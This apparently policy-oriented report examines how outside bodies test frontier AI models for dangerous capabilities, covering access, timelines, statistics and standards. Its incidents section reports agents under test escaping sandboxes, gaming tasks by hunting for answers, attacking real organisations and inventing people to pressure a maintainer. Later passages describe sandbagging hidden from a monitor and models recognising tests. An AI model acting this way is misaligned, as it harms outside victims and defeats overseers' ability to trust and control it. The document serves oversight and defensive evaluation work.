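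Running everything twice is expensive, so a body could run a small sample of tasks under both harnesses for every model, and do the full second run only where the gap could carry the model over the danger line. This would be cheaper than doing a full second run for every model that comes close to the line on the common harness, because with a gap as large as Astra's 36 points, "close" would have to include models that look quite safe.

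## Giving testers access and keeping the tests contained

To use the methods in the last section, a tester must be able to switch off a model's refusals, read its reasoning and run it for days. An outside tester can do these things only if the developer agrees. With its refusals off, the model will attack computers on request, so the tester must keep it away from computers outside the test. In 2026 several organisations failed to do this.

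### What a developer can hand over

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the calculations inside the model. White-box access gives a full view of them and lets the tester retrain the model. The table splits these kinds further, because black-box access can mean either the ordinary product or a version that never refuses.

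| What the tester gets | What she can find out | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the product | Whether a customer could get dangerous help | Little that it doesn't already risk with customers |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Misuse of the model by a dishonest tester or a thief |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed for lack of skill, refused or held back | Rivals could use the reasoning to imitate the model |
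| Probabilities of each next word, and some internal activity | How close the model is to an answer it rarely gives | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | What an attacker could get from the model with further training | Knowledge of how to remove the safeguards |
| A copy of the weights | Any of this, on tasks the developer never sees | Theft, which the developer can't reverse |

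Grey-box access is most useful when a model rarely gets something right. Suppose a model answers a question about a pathogen correctly 2% of the time. A tester who asks ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only wrong answers (0.98¹⁰). With grey-box access, she can see the probability of each next word and calculate the 2% directly. The calculation works for short answers, but not for an attack with 32 steps.

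Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. They would consider white-box access for a much larger jump, or when the decision to release the model depends on the test result. Release would depend on the result in the last stage of Hassabis's plan, in which a model has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

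Developers have reason to be cautious about giving testers access. Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a chain of breaches of third-party tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Every new tester adds another point where a breach could occur. Testers who work for several developers could also carry know-how from one to another. But a developer can offer most of the deeper access, including fine-tuning, through an interface that leaves the weights on its own machines. It can also log testers' activity and set their accounts to expire.

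### Fitting the work into 30 days

Here is one way to use the whole of Hassabis's review window, with no days off:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Connect the model, record its version and check that the test environment is sealed |
| 5–10 | Improve the harness and prompts on practice tasks |
| 11–17 | Main runs |
| 18–22 | Transcript review |
| 23–25 | Developer's reply |
| 26–29 | Repair of faulty tasks and repeat runs |
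| 30 | Final report |

A week for the main runs is enough only if the tester can run many attempts at once. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some attempts in its cyber tests took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Twenty 34-hour attempts would take 28 days one after another, but a day and a half in parallel. The developer therefore has to lift its usual limits on how fast a customer can send requests.

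Thirty days would still be generous by recent standards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for Irregular's pre-release tests, which involve thousands of simulations. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report published with the model), write that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate the model. The longest reviews they describe last more than 20 working days (about four weeks).

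Even so, 30 days may be too short to explain strange behaviour. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's test incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The larger weakness is that Hassabis sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model three days before release. A standard needs a minimum period for full reviews, perhaps with a shorter one for models that need only a comparison with an earlier model.

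The calendar also becomes unworkable if the developer keeps training the model during the review. For example, if the developer supplies a further-trained version at the end of day 20, the testers must repeat everything from the main runs onwards. That takes another 20 days, so the review ends on day 40.

A quick recheck of the new version is a poor substitute for rerunning the tests. One version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in three of ten attempts, and the other did so in six. Two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The body should therefore test one fixed version from the first day and restart the runs after any further training. If the developer has changed only a filter, the capability scores still hold, but the safeguard tests need repeating. The body should also keep access to the version it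 tested so that it can check later whether customers got the same model.

### Secrets on both sides

Testers want to keep their tasks secret from developers. If a tester runs the fifty-server test through the developer's interface, every task passes through the developer's machines and could end up in its training data. She could run the model on her own machines instead, but she would need the weights, which the developer wants to keep secret. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping or reading the requests, but the tester will struggle to verify that the developer complies.

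They can instead meet in a secure room. The developer installs the model on machines with no outside connection, the tester brings her tasks, and only the scores leave. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and personnel screening to protect secrets. A government can use a classified site, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for this, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. But few outside scientists could check the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also mentions dividing the job among several auditors as a precaution, so that each examines only part of a company's operations.

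CAISI is also looking for technical ways to evaluate AI systems while the data, models or benchmarks stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private information without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

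One possible design uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the tasks, and only the score comes out. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations. A sealed test is also hard to supervise. Nobody outside can see whether the model is doing something dangerous and stop it, so a monitor would have to run inside the enclave too.

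### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations. The main first-hand accounts are OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), with its September follow-up, and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
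|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 8–13 July | From January 2026 | 25–28 July |
| Internet access | Meant to be blocked | Left open by mistake | Deliberately allowed |
| Extent | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production workers; four private code repositories copied | Four incidents in seven runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| When the tester found out | 19–20 July | 23–24 July; one incident in August | 28 July |

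OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on a cyber exercise, with some safeguards disabled. The agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They left messages for one another on a shared internal service, got onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the solutions. OpenAI attributes this to a combination of impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal.

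OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. On 27 June an alert led its staff to the same exercise, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Most of the warnings came before 7 July. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

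OpenAI shut down the exercise and stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since isolated its test machines more tightly and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

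Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Five days of transcript review can therefore miss a serious incident, even when AI models do much of the reading.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they weren't in one, and were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

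Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular does not give the total number of incidents.

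AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

Ten runs included unsanctioned actions, and nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). This rate is a poor guide to how other tests would go because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Nobody was monitoring the test itself as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour three days after it began, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

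### Conditions for a safe test

These cases suggest conditions a tester should meet before receiving a capable model with reduced safeguards. One is isolation, with no internet access by default. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify this before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also wants them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. OpenAI's test machines already lacked direct internet access, so a standard should also cover every service a test machine can reach and assume that one of the barriers will fail.

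Irregular argues that a sealed test may understate the danger because real attackers use the internet. Testers can supply local copies of common tools and web pages, but these won't reproduce everything online. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A standard could require the same justification, and allow access only with a monitor already shown to be able to halt a run.

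Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means, since impossible or misconfigured tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. They should recheck invented company names before each evaluation, because someone may have registered them in the meantime. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false. Such instructions needn't lower the score, because the model can still use all its skill on permitted targets. Testers still need to isolate the model, because it may ignore the instructions.

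Tests have to be monitored live, which is difficult when the model is supposed to be attacking something. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, and a monitor catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to review about 100 false alarms for each real one, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A simpler rule would be to block any connection to an address outside an approved list, regardless of the model's reasoning.

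Someone also needs the authority to stop the test. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In an outside review, both the tester and the developer should be able to stop a run without the other's consent. The 30-day clock should also pause, or a tester near the deadline will be tempted to continue the run.

Finally, testers should quickly warn anyone their models may have harmed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a link, but this was four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Anthropic began notifying organisations three days after identifying its first incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. A standard could require notice within 24 hours of finding good evidence that a model has entered an outside system, even if the cause is still unknown.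 Confidentiality agreements would need an exception so that testers can warn victims without first asking the developer.

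## Turning scores into a decision

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the developer may release the model. The scores are rarely enough to decide this, because they come from a limited number of runs on tasks that are only proxies for the real danger.

### How much ten runs can show

Two versions of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack, one in three of ten attempts and the other in six. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. The gap between them could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, a tester would need a little over 40 runs of each version.

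A score of zero can also mislead. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so ten failures can't rule out a rate that high. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, as in the search for sandbagging.

Even 1% may be too high if the attacker can retry. Suppose a gang can make 100 attempts, and the testing body wants the chance of any success to stay below 10%. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.1%, and showing that would take roughly 2,800 consecutive failures. Nobody is likely to run a 32-step attack that many times in a 30-day review, so the body will need other evidence, such as which step stops the model and whether a person could help it past that step.

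These figures apply when every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model may nearly always break into some targets and never into others, however often it retries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular on ten long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. The average is what an attacker could expect with one try at each scenario, while the count of nine is closer to what a patient attacker would get.

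### Similar tasks count for less

Repeating the same tasks can't show how a model would do on different ones. The NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed set of tasks in a test (benchmark accuracy) from its performance on all the tasks that could have been in it (generalized accuracy).

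Suppose a model attempts each of the 50 servers ten times, and always breaks into the same 30 and never into the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with almost no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is also about 60%, but the margin of error is 14 points, the same as if it had attempted each server once. If the model instead had a 60% chance of breaking into any server on each attempt, the 500 attempts would cut the margin to about 4 points. A release decision should normally use generalized accuracy, because attackers will choose targets that were not in the test.

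Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method that resembles item response theory but treats task difficulties as random draws from a larger population of tasks. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. However, it relies on extra assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, adds that the question writers' difficulty labels for one set of science questions were only weakly related to how hard the models found them. A regulator who sets the danger threshold at tasks that experts call "hard" may therefore be setting it in the wrong place.

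The margins grow again if the tasks come in families. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, warn about this kind of dependence where a score decides whether a model meets a standard. If the fifty servers are ten variations on each of five flaws, a model that has mastered one flaw will probably break into all ten of its servers. The usual correction is:

effective number of tasks = number of tasks / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

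Here m is the number of tasks per family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the fifty servers give as much information as about nine independent ones, and the margin grows from 14 points to about 32.

Whole testing programmes can have the same problem. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results on AI progress came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so they can't confirm one another as results from 52 separate programmes could.

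Comparing two models is easier, because both can attempt the same tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Suppose one model breaks into 30 of the fifty servers and another into 38. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 16 points with a margin of error of 18, so it could be chance. But if the second model broke into nine servers that the first did not, and the first broke into only one that the second did not, the paired margin is about 12 points and the difference is probably real.

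### Above, below or undecided

Suppose the danger line is a 20% success rate on the simulated attack, and three models get 20 attempts each. The intervals below leave at most a 5% chance of error at each end.

| | Successes | Plausible true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0 of 20 | 0% to 14% | Shown to be below the line |
| Model F | 3 of 20 | 4% to 34% | Undecided |
| Model G | 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% | Shown to be above the line |

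The tests have not shown that Model F is above the line, but that is much weaker than showing that it is below. The body will release Model F if its rule is to block only models shown to be above the line, but Model F has to wait for more tests if the rule is to release only models shown to be below it.

The first rule also rewards a developer for testing less. A model that succeeded in two of three attempts would pass, because its true success rate could be as low as 14%. Under the second rule, a developer with a harmless model has a reason to pay for more runs.

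### OpenAI's verdicts on Astra

Developers usually describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with a High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with a Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

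In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI links scores to these descriptions by setting an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence and can find that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

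OpenAI's classification of Astra went from undecided to Critical in under a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

The main evidence came from two long experiments in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

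Two systems may not count as "many". Irregular used Astra to find more previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, although that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 35%. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the two successes would generalise. Calling Astra Critical was reasonable given the possible harm, but another body applying the same wording could have called the question undecided.

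OpenAI's biology verdict is harder to classify. OpenAI treats Astra as High, the level for helping novices create known threats, but not as Critical, the level that includes helping experts develop new ones. Astra missed the indicative thresholds on all four Critical tests. In one, its predictions of how well altered viral shells would package had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and treats its test results as lower bounds on ability, so the results support "not shown to be above" better than "shown to be below".

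To show that a model is below a threshold, a tester needs an upper bound on its ability. OpenAI calculates one for its High tests by counting refusals as correct answers. On 60 questions about practical lab knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra fell below it depends on how 16 questions that it didn't fully answer are counted. On 108 questions about faulty lab protocols, it scored 45% even with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. If those questions are a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true score is about 53%, so that test only just shows that Astra is below the threshold.

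Even this bound fails if the model deliberately gives wrong answers. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which Astra held back, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't hide its underperformance when researchers merely told it about the monitor. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to hide its underperformance, so low scores alone are weak grounds for a verdict of "below".

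### Setting the safety margin

How far below the line a model must score depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that holding back a harmless model costs $100 million in lost sales and useful work. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous one carries a 3.3% chance of an attack costing $300 billion, for an expected cost of $9.9 billion. These figures are only assumptions. If p is the probability that the model is over the line, the body should hold it back when:

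p × $9.9 billion > (1 − p) × $0.1 billion

That is true whenever p is above 1%, because a missed danger costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

To turn this into a passing score, take the fifty servers and a danger line of 50%. The standard error near the line is about 7 points. If all true rates were about equally plausible before the test, the probability that the model is over the line drops to 1% when it scores 2.33 standard errors below, or about 16 points. The same calculation works for other cost ratios:

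| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance that the model is over the line | Safety margin | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% | 9 points | 41% |
| 99 times | 1% | 16 points | 34% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 22 points | 28% |

The chance of an attack is the least certain number here and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it were 0.33% instead of 3.3%, the passing score would rise only from 34% to about 41%. The body can therefore set a useful margin from rough cost estimates.

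Testing on 200 independent servers instead of fifty also reduces false alarms, because it halves the standard error and therefore the margin. At a cost ratio of 99, a model scoring 40% would then pass. But the margin covers only random error. Astra's scores under two harnesses differed by 36 points, more than any margin in the table, so a body has to fix poor elicitation before it calculates a margin.

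Who chooses the margin matters because the two mistakes harm different people. A developer suffers much of the harm from a delay, while most victims of an attack would be strangers, so a developer has a reason to choose too small a margin. An outside body has the opposite incentive if people blame it for disasters but not for delays. Excessive caution harms the public too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI says they may also interrupt defensive security work, which could leave flaws unpatched for longer.

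### What a pass would certify

If developers must pass a test before selling a model in the United States, as Hassabis proposes, the rules must specify whether passing certifies limited ability, adequate safeguards or both. Astra would fail a test that required limited cyber ability, but OpenAI released it because it judged the safeguards sufficient.

Requiring limited ability is the simplest rule and doesn't depend on filters that someone might bypass. But it would keep the most capable models off the market, including for people who would use them to find and repair flaws. Requiring both limited ability and strong safeguards would have the same drawback, and would also require unnecessary safeguards on harmless models.

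A pass based on safeguards lets capable models onto the market, but it requires separate evidence that the safeguards work. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, where attackers try to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The chance of a successful attack is a different figure, because OpenAI has other defences, including filters and account monitoring. A body should therefore test the whole set of safeguards against attackers who can retry.

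A model should probably pass if evidence shows that it is below the danger line or that its safeguards are adequate for the ability it may have. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' frameworks prescribe safeguards for each level of capability, while others require a second assessment of the overall risk once the safeguards are in place. A body should require the second assessment, because a safeguard can be present without working.

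"Adequate" also needs a standard of proof. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but leaves the judgement to the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that this makes the commitment weak. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

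The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A common pass mark should not include such a clause, because one careless developer could then lower the standard for all the others.

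### Possible outcomes and new tests

The verdict on ability and the evidence on safeguards together suggest what should happen next.

| Verdict on ability | Safeguards shown to be adequate | Safeguards not shown to be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line | Release | Release |
| Undecided | Release with the safeguards | Delay for more tests |
| Above the line | Staged release | Repairs, then new safeguard tests |

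In a staged release, the developer gives the riskiest abilities to a few trusted users first. OpenAI did this with Astra, limiting advanced cyber work to a group of testers before extending it to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Staging reduces the harm from a mistaken verdict and gives the developer time to find weaknesses. A body should set the conditions for each expansion in advance, or commercial pressure may determine the pace.

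Repairs might include retraining the model to refuse more attacks or adding a filter. When the body orders a delay, it should name the evidence that would end the delay, such as another 40 runs or a successful safeguard test. Otherwise the developer can't plan, and the body may keep asking for more evidence.

A pass should apply to one version of a model under stated conditions of use. OpenAI's framework calls for new assessments when those conditions change enough to make the old assessments inapplicable, for example when customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights. It also calls for them when an update brings unexpectedly large gains in ability. A new product can also change what an existing model can do. In late September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. These agents can make many more attempts than a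 chatbot, so a body should at least check whether its earlier verdict still holds.

The body should also reconsider a pass when it learns that its evidence was wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark in September because of a misconfigured test. A similar mistake in a cyber test could put a model on the wrong side of the pass threshold. The body should also reconsider after a serious incident, when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, or when a better harness raises the scores of comparable models by more than the safety margin. Because the body might miss some of these events, a pass should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the body renews it.

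## Writing one method that all developers can follow

Suppose a testing body sets the highest passing score on the fifty servers at 34%. This limit treats developers equally only if any competent laboratory would give the same model about the same score. To make laboratories' scores agree more closely, the body can standardise the procedure (how testers run the model and mark its answers), the report (what they disclose about the test) and the tasks (the servers themselves).

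### Procedure, report and tasks

A standard can cover one of these and leave the others open. AITE, a voluntary NIST programme, mainly offers shared tasks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can submit any model that fits the programme's interface and evaluation criteria, and NIST runs it on data the developer hasn't seen. NIST warns against reading much into the early results because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.

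NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation) takes nearly the opposite approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that each organisation uses to build its own tests. Two companies could therefore follow it perfectly and still get scores that can't be compared.

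A reporting standard requires the least of laboratories, and it is useful even if every laboratory tests differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what the test is meant to show, what the tasks cover, which system they tested, what budget it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked that the result was valid. For Model D above, the report might read: "The model broke into 42 of 50 servers using its developer's harness, with its refusals turned off. It had 10 million tokens per server, and its score was still rising at that limit. Reviewers disqualified two further successes because the model had found the secret string in a log file." Because the score was still rising, readers can tell that 42 is a lower bound.

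Such details can matter even when the score is perfect. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still scored 100% on both versions of the question set, so it showed little sign of holding back. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples that implied these consequences, and in none of the comparison samples. Someone who saw only the score would not know that the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

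A common procedure can allow different settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including CAISI and AISI. Its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always marking answers in the same way, but allows testers to vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out the most a model can do.

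When a comparison of models as programming agents needs a shared harness, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI. A testing body should be wary of relying on one developer's software, because it may suit that developer's models best.

### A stable text with a replaceable annex

A set of test servers may be useful for only a few months, while a requirement to report the token budget could last for years. So a sensible standard would put the procedure and reporting requirements in a main text that rarely changes, and the tasks in an annex that the standards body can replace every quarter.

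The main text might require testers to run the model on every task in the current annex at least five times and to raise the token budget until the score levels off. It might also require preregistration, with testers agreeing on their experiments and drafting their report before they receive the model. This would make it harder to pick favourable settings afterwards. The annex would contain the fifty servers, the danger line and the starting budget, since budgets go out of date as quickly as tasks do. If the servers are secret, the body can still publish their number, their difficulty and the kinds of flaw they have.

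NIST has chosen a similar layout for a general standard on AI testing. Its outline of the planned text, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), puts definitions and processes in the main clauses and summarises individual test methods in an appendix. NIST's reason is that the field is changing too fast for detailed technical rules.

Another reason to keep tasks out of the main text is that international standards bodies could not revise a set of hacking tasks every quarter. NIST plans to submit its finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States on AI standards at ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If their AI subcommittee takes up the proposal, its members will have to agree on the text by consensus, and NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

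Each annex would need a version number. NAAIMES recommends the numbering system that programmers use, in which the first number changes when the design of the test changes significantly, the second when testers add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. But even a small bug fix can change who passes, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed. If scores have legal consequences, the body should also publish how much each new version changes the scores.

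When the body needs a new kind of test, it has to change the main text, even if the standard has a replaceable annex. Rules for question sets don't cover how to seal off a test machine or watch an agent while it runs. The NAAIMES guide leaves out agent tests because they raise extra problems of this sort. It also excludes safeguard tests and trials with human participants. To add the fifty servers to a standard based on that guide, the body would have to rewrite part of the procedure.

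Whoever controls the annex also controls how strict the standard is. Suppose a model breaks into 22 of the 50 servers (44%) and fails because the limit is 34%. If the body replaces ten of those 22 with servers that the model can't break into, the model's score drops to 24% and it passes. The main text can require the body to link the new version to the old one, but somebody still has to make sure that it does. If the tasks lack construct validity, every laboratory can follow the method correctly and get the same misleading score.

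### What the existing texts require

Nobody has yet written a complete method of this kind for frontier models. Several organisations have written parts of one, all voluntary.

NIST's AI 800-2 is the most general attempt at a procedure. It draws on CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with US developers, and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The network based its guide on AI 800-2 and still cited the draft in July. The two texts are not independent, since CAISI hosted the network's talks in December 2025 and reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

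As a starting point, the NAAIMES guide suggests using two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. With fifty servers, that could mean 3, 35 and 12. If the model scored 60% on the last twelve, the margin of error would be about 28 points, twice what it would be with all fifty. NAAIMES acknowledges that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages. A body with only a few expensive tasks should probably tune on cheaper ones and save the expensive ones for the final score.

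NIST's outline for a general standard is broader than AI 800-2 but less detailed. In its reply to the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared frontier models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Writing test requirements for that program is fairly straightforward because its inputs and risks are well understood, but nobody can list everything a frontier model might do. The Forum therefore asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, with different guidance for models and for finished systems, which often add safeguards. In July 2026, NIST still listed only the outline.

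The Forum also wants testers to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Marginal risk may matter for a release decision, but it is a poor basis for a common capability score because it falls whenever a rival releases a similar model.

The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments is too permissive to serve as a standard. The Forum calls it a snapshot of current practice and accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be equally valid. Such a rule would be hard to break, so outsiders can't use it to check a developer's work.

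International standards leave similar gaps. An ISO/IEC specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems, listed in the AI Standards Hub catalogue, sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system.

The Appia Foundation aims to turn such general texts into criteria an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, announced it in June. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the initial members, but Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not. The members write the specifications themselves, and meeting the specifications does not automatically satisfy any law, according to the testing company Nemko Digital, another founding member.

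Appia also wants companies to reuse evidence. If a developer shows that its model meets the relevant criteria, a firm that builds a product on the model could rely on that result instead of testing everything again. This would save money, but reusing capability scores is risky because the product may have a better harness or more memory than the tested model. The evidence should be reused only if the assessor also checks that those additions don't increase the model's dangerous abilities.

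| Text | Author | What it covers | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | NIST | Procedure and report, for automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 |
| Outline on AI testing | NIST | Terms and processes for AI testing in general | Outline, 2025 |
| Guide to automated evaluation | NAAIMES | Procedure, and records that testers should keep | Final guide, July 2026 |
| Report on capability assessments | Frontier Model Forum | Developers' current practice | April 2025 |
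| Playbook | OpenAI | Report, and the choice of harness | May 2026 |
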